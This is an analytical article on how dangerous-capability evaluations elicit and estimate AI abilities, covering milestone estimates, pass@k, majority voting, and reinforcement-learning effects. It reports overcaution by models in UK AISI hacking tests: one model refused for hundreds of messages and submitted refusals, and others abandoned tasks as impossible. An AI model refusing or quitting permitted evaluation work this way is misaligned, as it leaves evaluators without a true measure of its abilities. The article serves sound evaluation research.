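Many dangerous tasks are too hard for an agent to complete even once in a test. We can learn little from that result alone. An agent with a 1 in 400 chance of success has a 78% chance of failing 100 attempts in a row, and each attempt may take hours. In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed ways to estimate such small chances. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes and tests two of these methods.

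One method divides the task into milestones. The evaluator starts the agent at each milestone as if it had completed the earlier ones, measures how often it reaches the next, and multiplies these rates to estimate the success rate on the full task. Suppose a task has two stages and the agent completes each 1 time in 20. Of 100 full attempts, only about five will reach the second stage. Running each stage separately 100 times costs about the same and gives the evaluator far more information about the second stage. In a simulation of this case, the variance of the estimate was 9.5 times lower than with full attempts.

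If the agent can't get past a milestone, an expert steps in and the evaluator measures how much help the agent needs. The unit is the bit, from information theory. Picking one option out of eight takes three bits, because three yes-or-no answers can identify it ($2^3 = 8$). An agent equally likely to choose any of the eight would pick the right one without help 1 time in 8. Two such choices would take six bits, and the agent would get both right 1 time in 64. In general, $b$ bits of help correspond to a $2^{-b}$ chance of succeeding without help.

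The model's options are rarely equally likely, so the DeepMind team refined this. The software samples a number of possible next actions and ranks them by the probability the model gives them. The expert then takes the first one that seems to make progress. If it is number $i$ on the list, the help costs

$$\log_2\big(i(i+1)\big)$$

bits. The top option costs 1 bit, the second about 2.6, the third 3.6 and the eighth 6.2. If the expert picks options 1, 3, 1 and 2 in a four-step task, the total is about 8.2 bits, and the estimated chance of unaided success is 1 in 2 × 12 × 2 × 6, or 1 in 288.

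Højmark and colleagues checked both methods on ten tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 could actually complete, so they could compare each estimate with the success rate over 100 full attempts. A longer account from the team, *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, adds a method of their own, in which the expert counts how many of the sampled actions would make progress. Six of the ten tasks came out as follows:

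| Task | Observed success (%) | Milestones (%) | Bits of help (%) | Share of useful actions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Debug a script and use its output | 40 | 36.4 | 5.0 | 29.8 |
| Write and reuse a number-sequence script | 76 | 66.6 | 13.8 | 64.8 |
| Follow puzzles through a set of folders | 79 | 39.2 | 0.4 | 36.7 |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 91 | 55.6 | 0.2 | 23.9 |
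| Keep doubling a number | 96 | 95.2 | 0.4 | 98.4 |

The milestone estimates were below the observed rate on all ten tasks, and on seven the observed rate was outside the 97.5% confidence interval. They were much more accurate when Højmark and colleagues counted only runs that passed every milestone in the planned order. The estimates were too low because agents find other routes. One model solved a running problem in marathons per hour instead of kilometres per hour, so it never produced the expected intermediate result. Milestones suit tasks that can be done in hardly any other way, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, but few dangerous tasks are that rigid.

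The estimates from bits of help were far worse. Even when the model's first choice at a step is fine, the method adds one bit and halves the estimated chance of success. The doubling task has eight trivial steps, so its estimate is 1 in 256, or 0.4%, although the model completes the task 96% of the time. Changing the formula wouldn't fully solve the problem, because an easy task and a hard one can have the same number of bits. Adding pointless steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world", raises the bit count but barely changes the chance of success.

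This test also has limits. Nine of the ten tasks had success rates of at least 25%, while the DeepMind team designed its methods for rare successes. The expert method had only three runs per task, and Højmark and colleagues left failed runs out of the average, which can only have raised the estimates. The method therefore probably underestimates success rates by even more than the table suggests. This is a dangerous error, because an evaluator can't use a method that underestimates to show that a chance of success is small. The team's own method did better on most tasks, but it also greatly underestimated the success rates on the folder puzzles and the freon task.

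Tests that give models help can still be informative even if nobody converts the results into a probability. OpenAI's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for o3 and o4-mini, two 2025 reasoning models, describes a simulated break-in at a small online retailer. The models worked under three conditions: with only the goal and a login key, with a rough plan of the attack, and with part of the attack code. No model succeeded unaided or with the plan, though the plan helped o3 and o4-mini get noticeably further. With the code, both succeeded fairly reliably, while older models struggled and did not always read the code properly. Readers can relate these levels of help to different attackers. A skilled criminal could supply the plan, but someone who can already write the code may not need the model much.

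Failing every attempt without help is still limited evidence that a model can't succeed, because OpenAI ran only 30 attempts under each condition. At the usual 95% confidence level, 30 straight failures are consistent with a success rate of up to about 10% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker with 12 tries would get in about 70% of the time.

### Votes for biology, repeated attempts for hacking

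OpenAI's safety reports use different measures for different dangers. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports a score of 69% on a test of tacit knowledge in biology, the practical know-how that people rarely write down. The score uses "consensus@10", a majority vote over ten samples. The number of votes has since grown. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' safety reports, describes one developer that used consensus@32 for multiple-choice biology questions, pass@12 for hacking tasks and often pass@1 for tests of self-improvement.

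The choice depends mainly on whether the attacker can recognise a success. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a standard hacking exercise, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text in a vulnerable system. Finding the text proves that the attack worked, so pass@12 is a reasonable measure because an attacker can try twelve times and ignore eleven failures. It may overstate the model's ability if failed attempts would alert the defenders of a real network.

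A novice who asks a model why a laboratory procedure failed has no such proof that an answer is right, and might need weeks of work to find out. But they can ask 32 times and use the most common answer, so a majority-vote score measures what they could get from the model.

Majority voting also affects the comparison with people. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) gives two human results for what appears to be the same biology test, 57% for the median expert and 80% for a consensus of experts. GPT-4o's 69% falls between them. The consensus is arguably the fairer comparison because a vote also combines several answers, but the median is more useful to a developer who wants to know what a model adds to one person's knowledge.

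Voting doesn't settle whether the questions measure the right thing. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a critique of the safety case for o1-preview, objects to using multiple-choice tests as stand-ins for help in a laboratory. The results would be reassuring if the tests were clearly easier than helping a novice and the model clearly failed them, but the critique finds that OpenAI's report made neither evident.

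The hacking scores show how much can change between two cards. With 12 attempts at each challenge, OpenAI's models solved:

| Model | High-school level (%) | College level (%) | Professional level (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 50 | 25 | 16 |
| o1 | 46 | 13 | 13 |
| o4-mini | 80 | 55 | 41 |
| o3 | 89 | 68 | 59 |

The o1 model scored lower than its predecessor, o1-preview, and OpenAI attributes the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following. Under METR's guidelines that would be a warning sign, because a new model should not be worse at the basics than its predecessor, and the evaluator should correct the problem before scoring. OpenAI nevertheless rated o1's cybersecurity risk as low. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that o1 did so unreasonably badly on many of these tests that he would not take them seriously as assessments.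 The higher scores of the later o3 model lend his argument some support. OpenAI credits o3's improvement to better use of tools and of long attempts, which elicitation can also improve. However, o3 was also a stronger model in other ways, and nobody has shown how much of the gain o1 could have matched with better elicitation.

A table of laboratory-related computer tasks in the o1 card has columns headed "pass@10", but the text describes the numbers as success rates over ten attempts. GPT-4o's entry for ordering DNA online is 10%. If that means one success in ten tries, its pass@10 on those runs is 100%. The older GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% on the same task and o1 scored 0%, which looks more like a fault in the set-up than a difference in ability.

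OpenAI called its results for both o1 and o3 lower bounds, since more prompting, fine-tuning or longer attempts might bring out more. By August 2026, however, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* said the company ran capability tests at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". Testing at maximum effort is useful because it gives the best score among the product's settings, but an outsider might exceed that score with different tools or more attempts. The following month OpenAI (2026) released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, so the scores in the table are now of interest mostly for the method.

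A developer can also apply safeguards before the tests are conclusive. According to its *ChatGPT agent* card, OpenAI treated its 2025 agent as highly capable in biology, with the safeguards that go with that rating, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

METR's protocol used the average success rate rather than majority voting or pass@k. Its tasks are mostly routine steps, and an autonomous agent would have to complete dozens of them in a row. An agent that manages each step 10% of the time would complete a chain of 12 about once in a trillion tries, so solving a step once in many attempts is weak evidence that it could complete the chain. METR also worried that counting a task as solved if the agent succeeds at least once would give noisy results, and that evaluators would be tempted to rerun the test until they got the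 result they wanted. For a task such as building a biological weapon, where one success is enough, METR suggested giving the agent perhaps ten times the budget and letting it decide how to split that among parallel attempts, retries and one long effort.

### The UK institute's checklist and transcripts

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) described the elicitation checklist its teams use. Part of it is ordinary experimental practice. Researchers set a baseline before they try to improve on it, decide in advance what kind of analysis they will do, and run a pilot first. They must keep the test tasks from leaking into the tuning of prompts and tools, and consider whether the tasks they tune on resemble the ones they report results on.

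The AI Security Institute also has its researchers report the techniques that did not work, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat them. These negative results also help in judging a low score. A model that still fails after twenty documented attempts to improve it is probably closer to its limit than one that fails with a single prompt. The rest of the checklist covers how to write prompts and agent programs, including how to find and fix egregious failures. The institute treats some of that advice as evolving norms, because skill in elicitation is partly intuitive and often doesn't transfer from one model to another.

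Finding such failures requires reading what the agents did. In a separate case study, UK AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models, which two developers had released between February 2024 and May 2025. Each model made ten attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once. Many transcripts ran to more than 10,000 words, so the team read a sample by hand, then used keyword searches and another language model to look for the same problems in the others.

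The worst problem was a model the team calls B4. In about 30% of its attempts, it did almost nothing but refuse repeatedly for some 800 messages. It usually entered the refusal into the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. B4 hardly used the main programming tools on seven of ten sampled tasks that no model had solved.

That pattern matters for pass@k because extra attempts don't help if the model refuses the same tasks every time. If it instead refused at random 30% of the time, ten attempts at each task would nearly always include several real ones, and the score would fall only slightly. UK AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 was able to solve the tasks the model had not tried.

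Other models started work and then gave up. They declared the task impossible, asked the user for more information or wrote long farewells, and rarely tried their tools again. Three models from one developer included a tool call in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the agent program is designed for one in nearly every message. The team thinks different instructions might raise that rate. Two reasoning models from the other developer hardly used their reasoning mode even though the team had set it to "high". An evaluator who checked only the settings would have wrongly assumed that these models' scores reflected lengthy reasoning.

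The study didn't establish how much any of this lowered scores, because the team did not rerun the tasks with the problems fixed. Some evaluators instead adjust scores for refusals. SecureBio, which tests models on biology, did this when comparing models, after finding that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its tests. Adjusting is better than counting every refusal as ignorance, but it can mislead if the questions a model answers are easier than the ones it refuses. Testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse would measure capability more directly, but usually only the developer can provide one.

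## 2024 to 2026: what hints and votes add to models trained to reason

OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, write long chains of thought even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. Their developers trained them to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training makes the successful ones more likely. A standard score for such a model therefore already includes some of the gain that evaluators once needed a prompt hint or a majority vote to get. If hints and votes now add little, the standard score is a better guide to what the model can do.

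### How long reasoning became the default

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the usual method of training models to reason, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A developer starts with a base model, or one already trained on examples of long reasoning, and a large set of problems whose answers a program can check. The model samples several solutions to each problem. A solution earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the key or its code passes the tests, and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to write or grade the reasoning. Training then makes the rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely.

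GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this, compares each solution with the others for the same problem. The weight of solution $i$ in the update is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation. If two of eight solutions are right, each right one gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

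The reward averaged over all problems is the model's pass@1, so the training directly raises the score most benchmarks report. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, on about 7,500 competition problems. Training with GRPO raised its single-sample accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, from 64.5% to 77.5%.

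Some of the gain from this kind of training comes from how the model presents its answers. When Chen and colleagues accepted a right answer in any box in the response, the base model's scores improved on every benchmark, so it had been losing marks for where it put its answers. A model rewarded only for answers the checker can find will learn to put them where the checker looks. Evaluators used to get answers into the expected place by adding a closing phrase to the prompt.

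### What prompt hints still add

Instructing a model to reason step by step still makes a large difference compared with asking for an immediate answer. *Does Self-Consistency Improve the Recall of Encyclopedic Knowledge?* (Hoshino, Honda and Zhang, 2026) compared the two on GPT-4o, a 2024 model without reasoning training. The instruction raised its GSM8K score from 46.9% to 84.2%. On MMLU, it added 14.9 points in subjects that involve symbolic reasoning, such as physics and accounting, but only 1.6 points in subjects that mostly test recall.

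A reasoning model already writes out its steps, so an instruction to do so should add little. Some developers instead provide a switch that turns reasoning on or off. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* tested four open models with reasoning and four without it on MATH-500. Two Qwen3 models were in both groups because they have such a switch. Single-sample accuracy was 94.8% to 96.4% with reasoning and 84.4% to 90.2% without it.

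A newer trick is to include the whole prompt twice. A language model processes each token using only the text up to that point, so if the answer options come before the question, it processes them without any information from the question. When the prompt is repeated, the model can use the entire first copy while processing every token in the second.

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested repeating the prompt on seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek in early 2025. When they told the models not to reason, repetition was significantly better in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly worse. The largest gains came on tasks designed to show the effect. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at finding the 25th name in a list of 50 rose from 21.3% to 97.3%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops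 did not help, so the benefit came from the repeated text.

When Leviathan and colleagues told the models to think step by step, repeating the prompt significantly improved scores in only 5 of 28 comparisons, lowered them in one and made no significant difference in 22. The significance threshold was a lenient 10%, so luck alone could produce about three significant results in 28. The researchers expected repetition to add little here, because a chain of thought often starts by restating the question, which already gives the model a second copy.

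The test covers models prompted to reason, so it gives only indirect evidence about models trained to reason. But Leviathan and colleagues point out that models trained to reason often learn to restate the question too. The result also applies only to hints that add no information. A hint that supplies a missing fact or part of the answer can still help a reasoning model that can't recall or derive that information itself.

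### How much voting still adds

In 2022, voting raised PaLM 540B's GSM8K score by 18 points, but the gains in more recent tests are mostly much smaller. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) tested two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 150 questions per benchmark. The table also includes GPT-4o's results from Hoshino and colleagues and two small models' results from *When Self-Consistency Backfires*. The small models were tested on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each.

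| Model | Test | Samples | One answer (%) | Vote (%) | Gain (points) | Errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 16 | 70.1 | 80.9 | 10.8 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | 16 | 84.4 | 89.0 | 4.6 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 16 | 90.1 | 93.4 | 3.3 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 16 | 67.9 | 74.4 | 6.5 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | MMLU | 20 | 87.86 | 88.93 | 1.1 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MATH-500 | 15 | 98.0 | 99.6 | 1.6 | 80 |
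| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA Diamond | 64 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 2.7 | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B | GPQA Diamond | 64 | 27.3 | 31.3 | 4.0 | 6 |

On GSM8K, voting adds fewer points as Qwen2.5 gets larger, the opposite of the trend in the 2022 models. But it removes about a third of the errors at every size. The Qwen2.5 models score 70% or above before voting and have little room to improve, whereas the 2022 models started low enough for larger ones to gain more points.

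Voting raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 1.6 points but used 15 times the tokens. Loo argues that voting has become wasteful, and at that ratio it often is. But the gain removed four-fifths of the model's errors, which could justify the extra tokens for someone who needs very reliable answers. That share is uncertain because the model made so few errors. The method also differed from a plain vote, since a second model read the samples and chose the most consistent answer.

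Loo also suggests that extra samples can do harm on easy questions, because the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored slightly lower on MATH-500 with more than 15 samples than with 10. This evidence is weak because Loo tested that model on only 250 questions and gives no confidence intervals. The model's whole gain on the other benchmark, HotpotQA, was 0.4 points, or one question. A plain vote seems to do almost no such harm. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, a vote over eight samples made the answer wrong on at most 0.2% of the questions that a model mostly got right.

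The GPT-4o result is better evidence that voting still works, because it is statistically significant and one point on MMLU is about 150 questions. Hoshino and colleagues used only a step-by-step instruction and 20 votes, and came within 1.2 points of the best score Microsoft's elaborate prompts had produced with GPT-4. They also cite an estimate that more than 9% of MMLU questions contain errors, so much of the remaining 11% may be out of reach for any method.

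Voting also added 0.9 points in the recall subjects, compared with 1.6 in the symbolic ones. GPT-4o gave different answers to the same recall question, each with a plausible justification, and voting favoured the answer the model justified most often.

### When the wrong answers agree

Voting raised the average GPQA Diamond scores of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B but made both models less likely to be right on most of the questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* compares each question's expected accuracy with one sample and with a vote over 64 samples. Voting lowered it on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

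This can happen because a vote over many samples pushes accuracy on each question toward 0% or 100%. Suppose a model answers three questions correctly 30% of the time and gives the same wrong answer 40% of the time. It answers two other questions correctly 50% of the time, with its errors spread over several answers. Its single-sample score is 38%. With enough votes, it always gets the first three wrong and the other two right, so its score is 40%. The score rises even though accuracy fell on three of the five questions, because each of those lost 30 points and each of the other two gained 50.

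The backfire rates come from two small models without reasoning training, and Llama's single-sample score is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The study also tried three reasoning models through a paid service on a small budget, but could not get comparable results from any of them. Qwen3.5-9B gave no answers with limits of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens because it used every token on reasoning. With a limit of 8,192, it answered about 59% of the time.

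*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* provides the best evidence on reasoning models. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one normally mixes up the effects of size, training data and reasoning. The study avoids this by running Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off, keeping the weights and prompt the same. It also includes four other open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,171 questions eight times in each setting tested, for a total of 74,944 samples.

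The main measure is the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. If $n$ of the samples for a question are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, the chance is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If a model's five wrong answers are 12, 12, 12, 7 and 9, $C$ is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4), or 0.3. If all five are 12, $C$ is 1. A right answer with three votes would tie with 12 in the first case and lose to it in the second.

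These are the averages for Qwen3-32B. AMC, like AIME, is a mathematics contest, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question.

| Test | Chance that two wrong answers match, reasoning off (%) | Reasoning on (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 29.7 | 48.7 |
| AIME | 9.6 | 19.3 |
| AMC | 16.3 | 59.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 60.9 | 74.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 59.0 | 77.1 |

The rate also rose on all five tests for Qwen3-8B. When the study compared only questions that both modes got wrong at least twice, the rate still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data, by a median of 12 points. This suggests that the rise isn't only because the reasoning mode fails on harder questions, where errors might agree more anyway. Reasoning seems to remove many scattered errors and leave those the model makes consistently.

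This should make voting less useful, but voting removed at least as large a share of errors with reasoning as without it. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight removed a quarter of the errors in both groups. On the other four tests, voting removed 16% of the errors with reasoning and 9% without it. The gain in points on MATH-500 was smaller for the models that reasoned (1.1, against 3.5 for the others), but the study calls this comparison invalid because the reasoning models had only about a third as many errors left to fix.

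Reasoning also reduces the number of questions on which matching wrong answers can win the vote. They can win only when fewer than half the samples are right. For the two Qwen3 models, that happened on 36.9% of questions with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on. On such questions, voting seems to work less well for reasoning models. It found the right answer 9.8% of the time, compared with 14.4% for the other models, although the difference could be due to chance.

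In both Qwen3 models, agreement among samples predicted correctness slightly less well with reasoning on than with it off. Larger models also make consistent mistakes. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* cites a 2026 test in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about 90% of financial questions correctly. In 60% of their errors, a model gave consistent answers to at least four-fifths of the reworded versions of the question. The two models also shared such errors 3.5 times as often as chance would predict, so voting across different developers' models won't fix all of them.

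### Rethinking, judging and checking

If more votes won't help, an evaluator could use the tokens to have the model plan, criticise its own work or choose its best attempt. Wang, Jain and colleagues found in 2024 that plain voting usually did better than such methods with equal compute, but they used 100 questions per dataset and gave no confidence intervals. Mirzaei repeated the comparison with more questions and confidence intervals, counting the tokens the model wrote under each method and comparing the method with a vote that used the same number.

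No method reliably beat majority voting in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method did reliably worse. In all ten, the model was assessing or rewriting its own work. In one test, Mirzaei had the model choose the best of eight samples and compared its choice with a majority vote over the same eight. The vote scored 8 points higher on GSM8K and 11 points higher on MATH-500 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but only 2 points and 1 point higher for the 7-billion-parameter model. The gap did not close in the same way for methods that made the model revise its answers. At the largest size, they still scored 4 to 10 points below a vote that used the same amount of compute.

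Self-assessment can also fail unnoticed. In Reflexion, a method that retries when the model judges its answer wrong, the smallest model judged every answer correct and never retried. An evaluator could report that reflection didn't help this model, even though the model never used it.

Mirzaei's results don't show that these methods are useless for frontier models, because the largest model tested had 7 billion parameters and no reasoning training, and the tests could typically detect only differences of five points or more. The falling penalty for letting a model choose among sampled answers suggests that a stronger model might choose better than a majority vote.

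Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested three open reasoning models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, on 150 recent competition problems. A vote over 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one sample was right 87.7% of the time, so even a perfect way of choosing among the samples would have added only about 9 points. Minerva's vote was right on only half of the MATH problems it had solved at least once. Minerva had 256 attempts rather than 16, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they fit the idea that reasoning training makes right answers more frequent among the samples.

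In more than half of the cases where the vote was wrong, none of the 16 samples had the right answer, so the model needed new answers rather than a better way to choose among them. Ma and Zhang gave it eight more tries and replaced the original vote only if enough of them agreed on a different answer. More reasoning by the same model rarely changed the answer. Having the model write programs and running them worked better. When at least six of the eight programs had to agree, they corrected 2.6 votes per 100 and made no correct vote wrong. The gain is small, but running a program provides a result that the model didn't have to work out in its own text.

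Help from a more accurate model corrected up to 9 votes per 100. But Ma and Zhang found no case in which combining two models clearly beat using the stronger one alone. An evaluator who wants to know what a user could achieve with several models should therefore start by testing the best one alone.

### New ability or better odds?

Yue and colleagues started a dispute in April 2025 about what reinforcement learning does to a model. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. With one attempt per problem, the trained versions did better. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On a set of undergraduate-level science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model's score was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained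 version's when each had 128 attempts per problem.

A simple case shows how both results can be true. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0.01%. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 10.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves the first problem at least once and has a 92% chance of solving the second, for an average of 96%. The trained model almost never solves the second, even with 256 attempts, so it scores about 51%.

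Training can lower a model's success rate on a problem it rarely solves, because most batches of attempts contain no right answer. At a 1% success rate, eight attempts include a right answer only about 8% of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that the model can settle on a wrong approach before it has seen a rare right one, and that the losses should mostly affect such borderline problems.

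Yue and colleagues conclude that current training makes a model more likely to use reasoning that the base model could already produce, rather than teaching it new reasoning. In their view, training therefore turns part of the base model's pass@k into pass@1. The base models solved nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. They also gave high probability to the trained models' solutions, though this check used only two problems. In contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's solutions raised its pass@k at every number of attempts.

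One objection to pass@k is that it counts lucky answers. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were right. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

This answers only part of Yue and colleagues' case. They read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved, and found at least one sound solution by the base model for 24 of the 25 problems. They saw the same crossover in programming, where code rarely passes every test by luck. Wen and colleagues relied on an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning, although they checked some of its verdicts by hand. They also prove that the training favours correct reasoning if it reaches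 the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. But the base model could still have been able to produce correct reasoning before the training.

Chen and colleagues offer a stronger reply, arguing that a fall in total pass@k can hide real gains because a model can learn to solve some problems while losing the ability to solve others. They identified problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts and tracked them through training. Some became solvable early, but as training continued, there were more problems that the model could no longer solve. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

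They explain the losses by where the training effort goes. A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts is almost certain to fall within 256, so more training on it can't raise pass@256. It can still narrow the range of solutions the model tries. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Since every attempt in such a group had failed, the model improved only by moving away from wrong solutions. They then built a method that gives most of the weight to these problems, and compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning:

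| Test | Base, pass@1 (%) | New method, pass@1 (%) | Base, pass@256 (%) | Ordinary training, pass@256 (%) | New method, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 37.1 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 24.4 | 37.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

The table is good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't have to reduce coverage, but weaker evidence that it expands coverage. On three tests the new method did no better than the base model, and the 10-point difference on AIME comes from only three questions. Failing 256 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. All of these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model and one training set.

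A small amount of outside help seems to have a larger effect. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, identified problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of these problems before continuing with reinforcement learning. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This supports Yue and colleagues' view that new methods mostly come from outside the model, though a model may need very few examples.

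*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar result in a controlled setting. Reinforcement learning taught models to solve problems with three to five parts if they had already seen two-part problems. It did not improve models that had learned only the separate skills, although the paper notes that another team got the opposite result.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of solving a long problem falls exponentially with the number of steps. If a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, it succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts. If training raises the rate to 95% per step, it succeeds more than once in three. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem it almost never solved before. For a safety evaluation, that is a new capability,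 because few attackers can make and check thousands of attempts.

The dispute is unresolved. The 2026 survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* suggests that training mostly sharpens what a model can already do but may unlock new behaviour on problems near the limit of its ability. The tests behind the dispute mostly use mathematics problems and models with at most 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake its base model.

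For open-weight models of this size, however, the crossover can come early enough to affect an evaluation. In Chen and colleagues' tests on MATH-500, the base model already beat the GRPO-trained version at eight attempts, 88.2% to 86.6%. Someone with an answer checker could therefore solve more problems with the base model than with the reasoning model the developer advertises. Evaluators should test both models when the developer publishes both.

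## 2026: scores reported as curves over computing budget

Most of the voting studies used questions that a model can answer in a few thousand tokens. By 2026, many benchmarks gave a model tools and a problem that could keep it working for hours, so the evaluator had to decide when to stop it. A cap of a million tokens on such a task can lower a score just as Verma's 256-token cap did on school arithmetic, but this effect is harder to notice because the model has clearly done a lot of work before it fails.

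In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute measured how these caps affect scores. They plotted each model's score against the tokens it had used, which gives a capability curve instead of a single number. They drew similar curves from the institute's hacking tests, which used a different set of models.

### Six models with large budgets

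The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which came out between May 2025 and March 2026. They worked on five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench 2.0, with 86 tasks to carry out at a command line;
- SWE-Bench Pro, with 100 problems from real software projects;
- FrontierMath, with 12 research-style mathematics problems on which the model can write and run code;
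- Humanity's Last Exam, with 100 expert questions from many subjects and no tools;
- HealthBench Hard, with 100 medical conversations, no tools, and a scoring guide written by physicians for each one.

Every model made ten attempts at every task, nearly 24,000 attempts in all. Each attempt had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, which covered both what the model read and what it wrote. When the record of an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier steps with its own summary. Otherwise, the attempt would have to end once its record exceeded the amount of text the model can take in at once.

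The model could also submit an answer and then keep working, up to 999 times. After each submission, a standard message prompted it to refine the answer or try something quite different. In half of the attempts, the model also received feedback on whether the answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and a fully correct answer ended the attempt. In the other half, it received only confirmation that the software had saved its answer. To prevent endless loops, the software stopped an attempt when another model judged three or more submissions in a row to be equivalent.

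McFadyen and colleagues kept these aids simple and used the same ones everywhere. They describe the results as a lower bound on what more elaborate elicitation could achieve.

### How to draw and read the curve

For each attempt $i$, let $s_i$ be the best score that any of its submissions earned, and $\kappa_i$ the number of tokens the model had used when it first earned that score. The attempt's curve is

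$$S_i(t) = s_i \, \mathbb{1}(\kappa_i \leq t)$$

which is zero until $\kappa_i$ tokens and $s_i$ from then on. The capability curve is the average over all attempts. If four attempts first succeed at 100,000 tokens, 800,000 tokens, 6 million tokens and never, the curve is at 25% after 100,000 tokens, 50% after 800,000 and 75% after 6 million. An evaluator with a cap of 1 million would report 50%.

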